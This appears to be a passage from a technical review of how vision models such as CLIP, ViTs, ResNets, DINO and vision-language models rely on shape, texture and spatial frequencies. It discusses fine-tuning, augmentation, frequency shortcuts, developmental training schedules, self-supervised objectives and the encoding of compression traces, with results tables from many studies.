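The two LAION scores for ViT-L/14 offer a rough test of whether the number of training images affects shape bias. The model in Tu and colleagues was trained on 80 million image-text pairs and the one in Vishniakov and colleagues on 2 billion, yet both scored 54%. Training on 25 times as many images therefore didn't have a large effect, though the comparison could hide a small one because the scoring and the length of training may differ.

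Comparisons between supervised and CLIP models also give little support to the idea that the number of training images drives shape bias, although these models differ in training objective as well as data. The Huge supervised ViT, trained on about 14 million labelled photographs, scored 57.1% on shape bias, while the Huge CLIP ViT, trained on 2 billion image-text pairs, scored 58.5%. The gap was wider between the Base models (39.8% for supervised and 46.4% for CLIP), even though the Base CLIP model was trained on fewer pairs than the Huge one.

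*Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) examined training length by following one CLIP-type ViT-B/16 from random weights through 65 epochs. For each cue-conflict image, the study recorded whether a caption naming the shape class or one naming the texture class matched better. Guessing would give 50% on this two-way choice, so the scores aren't comparable with those in other studies.

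Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found that the model's texture bias was strong early in training and then fell. Its sensitivity to random noise followed a similar course, while its accuracy on ordinary small images kept rising. They infer that the model first learns low-level features and later more abstract, shape-based ones. Texture bias and noise sensitivity had a correlation of 0.62 across training, but this is weak evidence for a shared cause, because any two quantities that decline over the same training run will be correlated.

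The order may not conflict with what Wang and colleagues found in small convolutional networks, which learned coarse layout first and fine detail later. They filtered images by frequency, and textures can be coarse, so a model could pick up coarse textures early without using much fine detail.

### Fine-tuning can undo the gain

In Gavrikov and colleagues' test, a CLIP ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel input had a shape bias of 59.8%, but a version fine-tuned on ImageNet had only 32.1%. The share of images on which the model named either the shape or the texture class barely changed, from 83.75% to 82.75%. Multiplying these shares by the shape bias shows that shape decisions fell from 50% of all images to 27%, while texture decisions rose from 34% to 56%, so the fine-tuned model had switched cues on a large share of the images.

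ImageNet's photographs don't seem to be the main reason. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned two CLIP models on ImageNet with different methods, and the table gives the resulting shape bias in percent.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 57.5 | 47.3 |
| Predicting class labels | 40.1 | 34.5 |
| Matching images to text | 56.1 | 44.8 |
| CoOp | 54.9 | 47.2 |
| Tip-Adapter | 57.9 | 48.7 |

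Shape bias fell by 13 to 17 points when the models were trained to predict labels, but by less than 3 when they were trained to match images to text. This comparison is informative because both methods used the same photographs. CoOp, which learns better text prompts, and Tip-Adapter, which adds a small module, also preserve shape bias, but this is expected because they leave the image encoder unchanged. Tu and colleagues suggest that shape bias depends on keeping the link between images and text.

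ViT-22B was trained only on labels and still scored 87% after fine-tuning on ImageNet, so such a link isn't necessary. However, it was already pretrained to predict labels, so fine-tuning changed its objective much less than it changed CLIP's.

Fine-tuning at higher resolution can also lower shape bias. In seven pairs of CLIP models, the version fine-tuned on 336- or 384-pixel images had a shape bias 6 to 12 points lower than the 224-pixel version, while its ImageNet accuracy was the same or up to 2 points higher. One likely reason is that raising the resolution has much the same effect as using smaller patches. A 16-pixel patch in a 384-pixel image covers about as much of the scene as a 9-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image. ViT-22B doesn't seem to fit this pattern between 224 and 384 pixels, so the effect may depend on the model or its pretraining.

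### Changing the score with a prompt

Gavrikov and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which pass the output of an image encoder to a language model. When the models had to choose a class from a list, most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%. GPT-4V's was 48%, though it refused to answer about 10% of the questions.

A larger language model did not consistently change shape bias. Three versions of LLaVA-NeXT use the same CLIP encoder with language models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. Their shape bias was 59.2%, 57.2% and 56.0% when choosing from a list, and 64.0%, 63.5% and 66.2% when describing the image freely.

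The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. Some prompts asked models to identify the "primary shape" or "primary texture" in an image, and another language model was used to search for more effective ones. InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little change in accuracy. That range is as wide as the gap between the Small and Huge supervised ViTs. In an earlier experiment, telling people to ignore shape also lowered their shape bias, from 96% to about 70%.

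A prompt can have this effect only if the encoder's output contains both cues. The score reflects which cue the model uses to answer, though the other may still be available. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so current models may score differently.

### A high shape bias can coexist with the use of fine detail

A model that classifies cue-conflict images by shape may still use fine detail to separate similar classes in ordinary photographs, where shape and texture indicate the same class. Shape and texture also don't correspond neatly to low and high frequencies.

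The label "texture decision" can mislead. Kim and colleagues found that outlines from the texture class survived the blending in some cue-conflict images, so a model that answers with the texture class may be responding to these small shapes.

A model's shape-bias score also depends on image quality. Gavrikov and colleagues added heavy random noise to the test images, which hid much of the texture. The shape bias of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT rose from 59% to as much as 89.5%, with no change to the model.

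ViT-22B's other results suggest that it still extracts fine detail. When classifying 5,089 kinds of plants and animals, a linear probe on ViT-22B was clearly more accurate than probes on smaller ViTs, especially with 224-pixel images. Dehghani and colleagues take this as a sign that the extra parameters help to extract detailed information. Some species differ in colour or overall form, so the result doesn't prove that the model uses high frequencies, but a model that ignored them would be unlikely to do so well.

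A model can have a human-like shape bias without having human-like vision in general. Dehghani and colleagues adapted ViT-22B to small images and tested whether its judgements of similarity between image patches agreed with people's. It scored 64.9, far below the other models in the comparison and only slightly above the 62.3 of an untrained copy.

Geirhos and colleagues also found that models were more accurate than people on high-pass images, while people were more robust on low-pass and cue-conflict images. This is consistent with models using fine detail better than people do, but the comparison covers many kinds of model and doesn't isolate the large ones.

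Gavrikov and colleagues ran the most direct test, building 1,200 images in which low and high frequencies conflict instead of shape and texture. Each image combines the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another from a different class. The researchers counted how often a model's answer matched the class of each photograph.

| Model | Shape bias (%) | Low-frequency share of decisions (%) |
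| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59.2 | 52.4 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3 | 34.5 |

InternVL-Chat 1.1 has a larger image encoder (6 billion parameters) and a higher shape bias than LLaVA-NeXT. Yet about two thirds of its decisions followed the high frequencies, compared with just under half of LLaVA-NeXT's. Two models can't establish a trend, and these two also differ in training. But the comparison does show that a more shape-biased model doesn't necessarily rely less on high frequencies.

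## What does the training data contribute?

Training does little to make a network sensitive to a frequency band that is almost empty in its training images. If a few frequencies are enough to identify a class, the network may learn little else about that class. Experiments on both effects suggest that the training data explain a good deal of a model's frequency reliance, although most of these experiments used ImageNet or smaller datasets.

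### Sensitivity follows the spectrum of the training images

A convolution multiplies each frequency in an image by a number, as the blurring filter [1, 2, 1]/4 does. In *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) use this to predict which frequencies a convolutional network will respond to. Their argument depends on weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. This penalty shrinks any weight that does too little to reduce the error.

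In a network with a single linear layer, the weight at frequency *k* is approximately

$$\hat v_k=\frac{\tau_k}{\lambda+\tau_k}\,\hat v_k^{\,\mathrm{LS}}$$

Here *τ*ₖ is the variance of the training images at that frequency, *λ* is the strength of the weight decay, and the last term is the weight that would best fit the labels without the penalty. Suppose the variance falls as 1/*f*² and *λ* equals the variance at 40 cycles per image. The weight at 4 cycles then keeps 99% of its unpenalised size, the weight at 40 cycles keeps half, and the weight at 112 cycles keeps 11%.

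Depth should strengthen the effect. In a stack of *L* linear layers, the response at a frequency is a product of *L* weights. If the weights are equal, a response of size *v* needs weights of size *v*^(1/*L*), which add *Lv*^(2/*L*) to the penalty. A response of 0.01 adds a ten-thousandth as much to the penalty as a response of 1 in a one-layer network, but a tenth as much in a four-layer network. Because weak responses add relatively more to the penalty in a deep network, training should concentrate the network's sensitivity on the frequencies where the images vary most.

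Godfrey and colleagues tested these predictions on nonlinear networks. They trained some networks on CIFAR-10 and on ten easy ImageNet classes, and others on copies of the same images with the low frequencies removed. They used gradients to measure sensitivity, averaging over all patterns of the same frequency. Networks trained on ordinary images were generally less sensitive to higher frequencies. When VGG networks, an older convolutional design, were trained on the filtered images, their sensitivity followed a U-shaped curve across frequencies, with the lowest point near the cut-off.

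In a family of networks with filters as large as the image, the curves matched the data more closely as depth or weight decay increased. The effect of depth was less clear in VGG networks trained on ordinary images, where the deepest networks were less sensitive to both low and high frequencies.

A gradient that weakens slowly with frequency can explain both these results and the apparently contradictory ones of Krishnamachari and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 networks had gradients that peaked at high frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues added up the power in each ring of the frequency grid, and the outer rings contain more frequencies, so the total can rise even as the power at each frequency falls.

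The theory has trouble explaining the left arm of the U, the sensitivity to low frequencies, because the filtered training images contained none. This sensitivity wasn't simply left over from the random starting weights, since untrained networks were often less sensitive to low frequencies. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that it comes from parts of real networks that the theory omits, such as nonlinearities, small filters and pooling. Aliasing may contribute, because it turns fine stripes into coarse ones inside the network.

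The predictions also failed in some networks with residual connections and in networks trained with a contrastive objective. Both features are standard in current models, so the theory applies better to older convolutional networks than to a CLIP transformer.

### Cropping, blur and noise

Data augmentation changes the training data without requiring new photographs. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) compares the effect of augmentation on shape bias with the effects of architecture and training objective.

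One test of whether convolutional networks find shape harder to learn than texture used large letters built from copies of a different small letter. The large letter served as the shape and the small letter as the texture, so the two differed only in size. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and training to learn the large letter. The preference for texture therefore seems to come from training on ImageNet.

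Random cropping is part of the reason models rely on texture. Standard training cuts out a piece covering 8% to 100% of each photograph and enlarges it to full size. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this often cuts off an object's outline but leaves its texture. When they trained a ResNet-50 on central crops only, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

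Random cropping also changes spatial frequency. Resizing a crop with 8% of the photograph's area to the photograph's full size magnifies its contents about 3.5 times, so a pattern with 100 cycles across the photograph has only about 28 across the crop. Training therefore presents the same fur texture at many frequencies, which is another reason not to equate texture bias with high-frequency reliance.

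Hermann and colleagues then added other changes one after another. The table gives percentages for a ResNet-50, and each row includes the changes above it.

| Training | Shape bias | Images labelled by shape | Images labelled by texture | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard random crops | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
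| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| + more frequent augmentation | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
| + longer training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

The share of images the network labelled by shape more than tripled, so its higher score didn't come only from getting worse at texture. The total gain of 43 points is about twice the difference between the Small and Huge supervised ViTs in Vishniakov and colleagues' study. The first two changes didn't reduce ImageNet accuracy, but the full set lowered it by 5.5 points.

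Architecture had a much smaller effect. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with local self-attention lowered its shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. The training objective mattered less than the augmentation used with it. A supervised ResNet-50 scored 21.9%, but 40.4% when trained with the heavy augmentation used in SimCLR, a contrastive method that learns from images alone. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR itself scored 37.0%.

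Hermann and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the training data matter most. Their experiments support this for shape bias in convolutional networks but don't measure reliance on each frequency band. Used alone, blur raised shape bias to 25.2% and noise raised it to 30.7%, which fits the idea that hiding fine detail shifts a network towards shape. But colour distortion, which isn't aimed at fine detail, raised shape bias about as much as blur did.

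### Frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that alone is enough for a model to recognise a class. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) built images from chosen frequencies to study how these shortcuts arise. Each of their four datasets had four classes, one of which contained frequencies from only a single band. A ResNet-18 learned that class first in every dataset, even when its band was the highest.

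Networks therefore don't always learn coarse patterns first. In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, networks learned coarse layout first because it predicted the labels best. The synthetic images show that a network can start with fine detail when that separates the classes more easily.

The 2023 team looked for shortcuts in photographs using ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time from its images and ranked the frequencies by how much the network's error rose. They then filtered all the test images to keep only the top-ranked 5% of frequencies, and measured how often the network still recognised the class and how often it gave the same label to images from other classes.

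When only the zebra frequencies were left in the images, a ResNet-18 recognised 80% of zebras and labelled 12% of the other images as zebras. It also confidently labelled a photograph of a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra. Zebra photographs have more energy at middle and high frequencies than photographs of the other classes, which makes the stripes an easy cue.

Augmentation and network size changed which classes had shortcuts. The table gives the percentage of each class that a network recognised from its own top 5% of frequencies.

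| Network | Airliner | Siamese cat | Zebra | Container ship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 80 | 80 | 54 |
| ResNet-18 with AutoAugment | 0 | 22 | 26 | 18 |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix | 8 | 34 | 16 | 88 |
| ResNet-18 with stylised images | 46 | 98 | 6 | 6 |
| ResNet-50 | 54 | 42 | 16 | 70 |

AutoAugment and AugMix both apply random distortions to the training images. AutoAugment weakened the shortcut in every one of these classes where the plain network had one, while AugMix weakened the shortcut for zebras but strengthened the one for container ships. Training on stylised images left a strong shortcut for Siamese cats, which the researchers attribute to shape. So a shortcut need not be a texture or lie in the high frequencies.

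### The same shortcuts in a transformer

If shortcuts come from the data, different architectures trained on the same images should be able to use the same shortcuts. In the 2023 study, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet-10 was tested on images filtered with frequencies found in a ResNet-18 that had been trained with stylised images. The ViT-B recognised 82% of Siamese cats and 92% of container ships. It also gave these labels to about a quarter of the images from other classes, so the filtering pushed it towards the two labels even when they were wrong.

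Wang and colleagues interpret both classes as cases of a shortcut passing from one architecture to another. The Siamese cat is a good example, since the ResNet-18 recognised 98% of cats from the same frequencies, but it recognised only 6% of container ships that way. For ships, the transformer could use information that the convolutional network couldn't use by itself. The signal still seems to come from the data, but architecture and training affect whether a model can exploit it.

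### Searching all of ImageNet

Removing one frequency at a time is slow and misses frequencies that matter only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, therefore search for whole sets of frequencies, moving from coarse to fine:

1. Divide the 224 by 224 frequency grid into patches of 56 by 56. Draw 500 random sets, each containing 60% of the patches.
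2. Filter a sample of training images with each set, so that only those frequencies remain, and record the model's loss for every class. The loss is low when the model gives the correct class a high probability.
3. For each class, keep the sets with the lowest loss.
4. Divide the kept sets into smaller patches, again draw 60% of them at random, and repeat the test. The patches shrink to 28, 14, 8, 4 and finally 2 frequencies wide.
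5. After six stages, take the best set for each class.

Each stage keeps 60% of what the previous one kept, so the final set contains 0.6⁶, or about 5%, of the grid. The search takes about nine days on one graphics card for ResNet-18, compared with an estimated 354 days for the older method. With ten classes, ResNet-18 identified 88% of airliners using the frequencies this search found, compared with 8% using those the older method chose.

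The team ran the search on four models trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-B and CCT, a compact transformer that begins with convolutional layers. The table shows how many classes each model could recognise in more than the stated share of test images using only 5% of the frequencies.

| Model | More than 10% | More than 50% | More than 70% | More than 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
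| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 5 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 520 | 54 | 7 | 1 |
| CCT | 781 | 142 | 34 | 3 |

Both kinds of architecture have shortcuts, and the two transformers have more than the two ResNets. But strong shortcuts are rare in the full ImageNet dataset. The 2023 team expected larger datasets to have worse shortcuts because the task is harder. In fact, the new search found shortcuts that identified at least 60% of images in six of the ten ImageNet-10 classes, but ResNet-18 reached that level in only 16 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A small set of frequencies has to separate a class from 999 others in ImageNet, compared with nine in ImageNet-10.

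These counts are probably too low, because a random search with limited time will miss some shortcuts. They also depend on how many frequencies the search keeps. When it keeps 22% of the grid, nearly every class passes the 10% mark. But the filtered images then look almost like the originals, so a model that recognises them hasn't necessarily learned a troubling shortcut.

"Window screen" is the only class for which ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B each recognise more than 90% of the filtered photographs. ResNet-18 recognises 94% of them but only 66% of the full photographs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model depends mainly on the shortcut and that this has kept it from learning other features of the class.

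A simpler explanation may be that the network labels many kinds of filtered image as window screens, because keeping a few scattered frequencies can itself leave a pattern like a screen's fine mesh. The 2025 measure can't rule this out because it counts only correct recognitions, whereas the 2023 study also counted false alarms.

### When shortcuts help and when they hurt

The models were more accurate on classes with shortcuts than on other classes, both on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted photographs. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions, they did worse on the shortcut classes. The team attributes the difference to texture, which mostly survives in ImageNet-C but not in ImageNet-R.

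The shortcut classes were already easier in ordinary photographs, so the ImageNet-C result alone doesn't show that shortcuts help. The reversal on ImageNet-R is stronger evidence that shortcuts have an effect, because classes that are easy in ordinary photographs would normally stay easy.

CCT has the most shortcuts but isn't fragile. It matches ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at about 80%, and beats it on ImageNet-C by 57.7% to 48.9%. CCT may use other features alongside its shortcuts, since it recognised its three classes above the 90% mark better from full photographs than from filtered ones.

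### Do large web collections contain such signals?

Current models learn from far larger and more varied collections than ImageNet. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) tested whether a model could still tell such collections apart. They took a million images each from YFCC, which comes from the photo site Flickr, and from CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. They trained a small ConvNeXt to identify which collection an image came from, then retrained it on altered versions of the images.

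| What the classifier saw | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Original images | 82.0 |
| Frequencies above 40 cycles per image, in grey | 79.2 |
| Frequencies below 40 cycles per image, in grey | 70.4 |
| Images rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
| One-sentence captions written by a model | 63.8 |
| Average colour only | 48.5 |
| Guessing | 33.3 |

With only the high frequencies, the classifier kept 94% of the above-chance accuracy it reached on the original images, and with only the low frequencies it kept 76%. Yet by the 1/*f*² rule, the high frequencies hold only about 22% of the energy. The classifier was tested on new images, so memorising the training set doesn't explain these results. When altered YFCC images were split at random into three fake collections, accuracy on new images stayed at chance.

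Much of this signal comes from what the pictures show. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and people, while DataComp has many products on plain backgrounds and digital graphics. The high-frequency images also keep the outlines of objects, and the classifier scored 73.2% on outlines alone. But it didn't depend on the whole layout, since it still scored about 80% when the researchers cut the images into 16-pixel squares and shuffled them.

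Invisible traces of processing probably play a smaller part. Accuracy fell by less than five points after an autoencoder compressed each image into a short code and rebuilt it, which should remove many traces of file compression. But one result suggests that the collections also differ in very fine patterns. With stricter high-pass filters, accuracy was higher with a cut-off at 150 cycles per image, which leaves only the finest diagonal patterns, than at 115. These patterns could reflect how each collection's files were resized or compressed, but the experiment doesn't identify their source.

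Zeng and colleagues show that large, varied collections differ from one another in every broad frequency range. This doesn't establish that a model trained on them relies on those differences, because their classifier was trained to identify the collection, whereas CLIP is trained to match images to captions. A fine pattern that appears in every DataComp image can't help a model tell one DataComp caption from another. It could help if the collections were mixed, because it would then suggest that the caption describes a product. Within a single collection, a trace matters only if it varies with the content, like the camera settings that Stojnić and colleagues linked to caption topics.

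Variety in the training data can still make models more robust. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's unusual accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of photograph came mainly from its more varied training images, and that language supervision contributed little. They measured accuracy on new test sets, not which frequency bands the models used, so a model could improve on their tests and still depend on fine detail.

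### Training that imitates infant vision

The same photographs can also affect a network differently depending on how they are presented during training. Newborn babies have blurry vision, poor sensitivity to contrast and little colour vision. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat et al., 2025) builds a training schedule from measurements of how these abilities develop from birth to age 25. In the main version, each pass through the data represents two months of life.

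Early in training, the schedule blurs the images and removes most of their colour. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, it also deletes every Fourier component of an image that is weaker than a threshold, which falls as the simulated child grows up. This removes much of the fine detail in photographs, because that detail is usually weak, but it keeps strong components at any frequency.

One study trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, a set of 1.5 million images in 565 everyday categories, and adjusted the schedule to favour either accuracy or shape.

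| Training | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on ecoset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary images throughout | 34 | 63.0% |
| Schedule favouring accuracy | 70 | 65.0% |
| Balanced schedule | 83 | 4.3 points below ordinary training |
| Schedule favouring shape | 90 | not stated |

The accuracy-favouring schedule doubled shape bias and slightly raised accuracy, so good performance on these categories doesn't require a strong texture bias. The balanced schedule also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including convolutional networks and ViTs.

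Blur contributed less to shape bias than earlier work suggested. In tests of the schedule's parts, blur alone gave a shape bias of 41%, blur and colour gave 44%, the contrast change gave 73%, and all three changes together gave 85%. Removing weak components therefore seems more important than removing high frequencies as such, although the two overlap.

Lu and colleagues also tested models without conflicting textures, using abstract shapes hidden in the arrangement of a natural scene. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified 9% of the shapes, and one trained with the shape-favouring schedule identified 36%. The much larger GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash identified 15% and 21%. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised images identified only 14%, even though such training gives a high shape bias. This is further evidence that a high score on cue-conflict images doesn't guarantee that a model can recognise global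 shapes.

Blurred test images give the most direct evidence about fine detail. As blur increased, the balanced network's accuracy fell much more slowly than the ordinary network's, roughly following human performance on objects and faces. Familiarity may explain part of this, since the balanced network had seen blurred images in training, but its resistance to other changes is harder to explain that way. For example, at the highest strength of a standard adversarial attack, it scored 39%, compared with 11% for the ordinary network.

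It isn't clear how much the order of the images matters. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the order of the stages, shape bias was noticeably lower than with the natural order. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj and colleagues (2025) found that order had a much smaller effect on robustness. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with strong blur first, then weaker blur, then mostly sharp images. Its average error on corrupted images fell from 24.6% to 17.6%, while its error on clean images rose from 5.4% to 6.6%.

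Blurring 20% of the images throughout training gave an error of 18.0% on corrupted images and 6.2% on clean ones. This achieved 94% of the improvement that staged training gave on corrupted images, with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. The two methods also overlap, because Raj and colleagues kept blurring a fifth of the images in the final stage to stop the network from forgetting what it had learned. For robustness to corruption, seeing blurred images at some point in training seems to matter much more than seeing them first.

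## What fine detail do supervised, contrastive and self-supervised models keep?

Blurring some of the training images makes a small network more robust to corruption. Several self-supervised methods build blur and similar alterations into the training objective, so the objective also affects which details a model keeps. The objective can lead a model to keep one kind of fine detail, such as the pattern of a bird's feathers, and suppress another, such as compression traces, even when both are high-frequency.

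### How each objective treats fine detail

Supervised training rewards any pattern that helps to predict the class, whatever its frequency.

View matching, the method behind DINO, MoCo v3 and SimCLR, rewards similar outputs for two altered views of a photograph. The alterations usually include random crops, colour changes and blur. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of *σ* pixels, applied to an image *n* pixels wide, multiplies stripes at *f* cycles per image by

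$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2/n^2}$$

With *σ* = 1 and *n* = 224, stripes at 32 cycles keep 67% of their strength, those at 64 keep 20% and those at 100 keep 2%. If an encoder relies on stripes at 100 cycles, its outputs for a blurred view and a sharp one will differ, and training will weaken that reliance. Enough detail near 32 cycles survives to help the encoder match the views.

Without such alterations, view matching could have the opposite effect. Both views come from the same file, so they share its compression settings and camera, and an encoder could match them partly by the traces these leave in the image.

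Masked image modelling rewards fine detail more directly, because the model has to predict hidden pixels. With a squared-error loss, each frequency counts in proportion to its energy. Under the 1/*f*² rule, the octave from 56 to 112 cycles holds about 15% of the energy, so predicting it perfectly would remove about that share of the error. The model can predict some of this detail, such as an edge that continues into a hidden patch. Where it cannot, as with the position of every hair, a blurred average gives the lowest squared error.

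Captions rarely mention grain or sharpness, so training a model to match images to captions doesn't directly reward or penalize it for keeping fine detail. Detail still helps if it shows which caption fits an image, as when captions name bird species. Compression and camera traces can also help if they correlate with certain topics, and CLIP-type training uses few image augmentations that would remove these traces.

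In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that captions can help with subtle distinctions. They trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million images, with the same ViT-B/16 architecture and number of passes. Linear probes on the two encoders were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO), but CLIP was far better at telling car models apart (74.7% to 54.1%) and better on bird species (52.3% to 43.0%).

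The researchers also examined pairs of images that one encoder rated as similar and the other didn't. CLIP tended to group images by object or by the text in them, and DINO by colour and style. DINO training normally distorts the colours of images, so the model's sensitivity to colour suggests that altering a property during training doesn't completely remove sensitivity to it.

### View matching and masked modelling

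*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares two ViT-B/16 models trained on ImageNet without labels, one with view matching (MoCo v3) and the other with masked modelling (SimMIM). It concludes that view matching favours low frequencies and shape, while masked modelling favours high frequencies and texture.

In MoCo's later layers, attention reached across the whole image and was nearly the same for every token, often tracing the outline of the object. SimMIM's attention stayed local and differed from token to token. Other view-matching methods, including DINO, had the same attention pattern as MoCo, and other masked methods had the same pattern as SimMIM.

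They also applied Park and Kim's Fourier analysis to the feature maps. The highest frequency was much weaker relative to the lowest in MoCo than in SimMIM, which would be expected if MoCo's attention adds nearly the same vector to every token.

However, the highest frequency on this token grid is only 7 cycles per image. The test shows that MoCo's tokens resemble one another more than SimMIM's do, but it doesn't measure the fine detail inside each token.

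Park and colleagues trained linear probes on the frozen models and added noise to one narrow frequency band of the images at a time. High-frequency noise reduced SimMIM's accuracy much more than MoCo's. On stylised images, MoCo relied more on shape than a supervised ViT did, and SimMIM relied more on texture.

The noise test is the best evidence for their claim about image frequencies, although it measures sensitivity rather than reliance. SimMIM's probe was also less accurate even without noise, and noise may change a weak classifier's answers more easily. After the researchers fine-tuned both models on ImageNet labels, the differences were smaller but in the same direction.

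The effect of masked modelling also depends on where the model reconstructs the image. SimMIM's last few layers reduced high frequencies and made classes harder to separate, which Park and colleagues attribute to those layers acting as a decoder. MAE, a masked method with a separate decoder, kept high frequencies until the encoder's last layer. Its decoder favoured low frequencies and produced blurred images, as expected from the squared-error argument.

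The two objectives work well together. Park and colleagues trained a model on a weighted sum of both losses, with a weight of 0.2 on view matching. It scored 68.8% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, compared with 66.2% for MoCo and 62.1% for SimMIM. It also beat both models at labelling every pixel of a scene. Its early layers amplified high frequencies and its last layers reduced them.

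Cui, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HAFI-VLM*, found that large encoders also each have their own frequency profile. They measured how the energy in each layer's token grid was divided among low, middle and high frequencies in CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised ViT. Each encoder's profile hardly varied across six benchmarks with very different images. Fully fine-tuning an encoder on questions about text in photographs barely changed its profile.

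The encoders differ in training data and patch size as well as objective, so the objective may not cause the differences in their profiles. The profiles cover frequencies of the token grid, so they leave out detail inside each token.

Cui and colleagues then tested whether extra frequency information would help LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that uses CLIP. They computed low-, middle- and high-frequency tokens directly from the image and inserted them at three depths of the encoder. Accuracy on questions about text in images reached 68.5%, compared with 64.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. CLIP's usual output may therefore lack some detail that the language model could use. But the modified model also had extra trained parts, including an adapter in the language model, and these may account for some of the gain.

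### Classifying images from their high frequencies

*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* tests fine detail more directly, by training and testing linear probes on images that keep only frequencies of 32 cycles and above. The table adds DINOv2 and SigLIP to the results for DINOv3 and CLIP.

| Encoder | Training | Accuracy on filtered images (%) | Share of accuracy on full images (%) |
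| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 56.1 | 65 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 49.5 | 60 |
| SigLIP | Image-text | 44.7 | 54 |
| CLIP | Image-text | 36.7 | 49 |

These scores measure encoding, not reliance. By that measure, the self-supervised encoders keep more class information from the high frequencies.

DINOv2 and SigLIP make the most useful comparison because, judging from the table, both were about 82% to 83% accurate on full images. A general difference in accuracy therefore can't explain their gap of almost 5 points on filtered images. But SigLIP beat CLIP by 8 points, and DINOv3 beat DINOv2 by nearly 7, so encoders with the same broad type of training can differ even more.

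DINOv2's advantage over SigLIP may partly come from its training images. DINOv2's developers collected web images that resembled existing datasets, including the training images of nine of the eleven datasets in this test.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn both to match views and to predict a teacher network's outputs for hidden patches. This makes them closer to the combined model that Park and colleagues trained than to MoCo, so these results need not contradict Park and colleagues' finding that view matching favours low frequencies. The probe can't measure how much the hidden-patch loss contributes.

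*Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* suggests that DINOv3 does better on visually detailed tasks because it keeps high frequencies. Its largest gains over SigLIP were on aircraft models (12.3 points) and satellite images (4.7 points). Liu and colleagues' experiment makes this explanation less certain, because CLIP was better than DINO at similar tasks when both learned from the same images. Their DINO was a smaller-scale model, and they didn't filter the images, so the two studies don't directly conflict. But high accuracy on similar-looking classes doesn't by itself show that an encoder keeps more high-frequency information.

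Image-text training also doesn't always produce weak visual features. When the researchers added DINOv3's outputs to those of another encoder, accuracy with sixteen images per class rose by 6.5 points for CLIP and 3.3 for SigLIP, but only 0.6 for PE-Core-L. PE-Core-L is also an image-text model, but its developers regularised its training heavily. It apparently already captures most of what DINOv3 contributes to these tasks, at least on full images.

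### Traces of processing and cameras

Encoders can also keep fine detail unrelated to the subject of a photograph. Ramos and colleagues tested this in 47 encoders: 24 image-text models, 11 supervised models and 12 self-supervised models.

They first processed ImageNet and iNaturalist photographs in known ways, then trained a linear classifier on each frozen encoder's outputs to identify the setting. There were four tasks:

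- **JPEG compression** had six settings, combining three quality levels with two ways of storing colour.
- **Sharpening** had three strengths, including none.
- **Resizing** left the image unchanged, halved its width and height, or doubled them.
- **Interpolation** used one of four methods to calculate the new pixels when resizing.

On ImageNet, some image-text models exceeded 80% accuracy at identifying JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing. For JPEG, guessing would score 17%, and identifying the quality level perfectly without knowing how the file stored colour would score only 50%, so the best models must encode both. Interpolation was the hardest to identify, although the best image-text and supervised models still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. Self-supervised models generally did worst on all four tasks.

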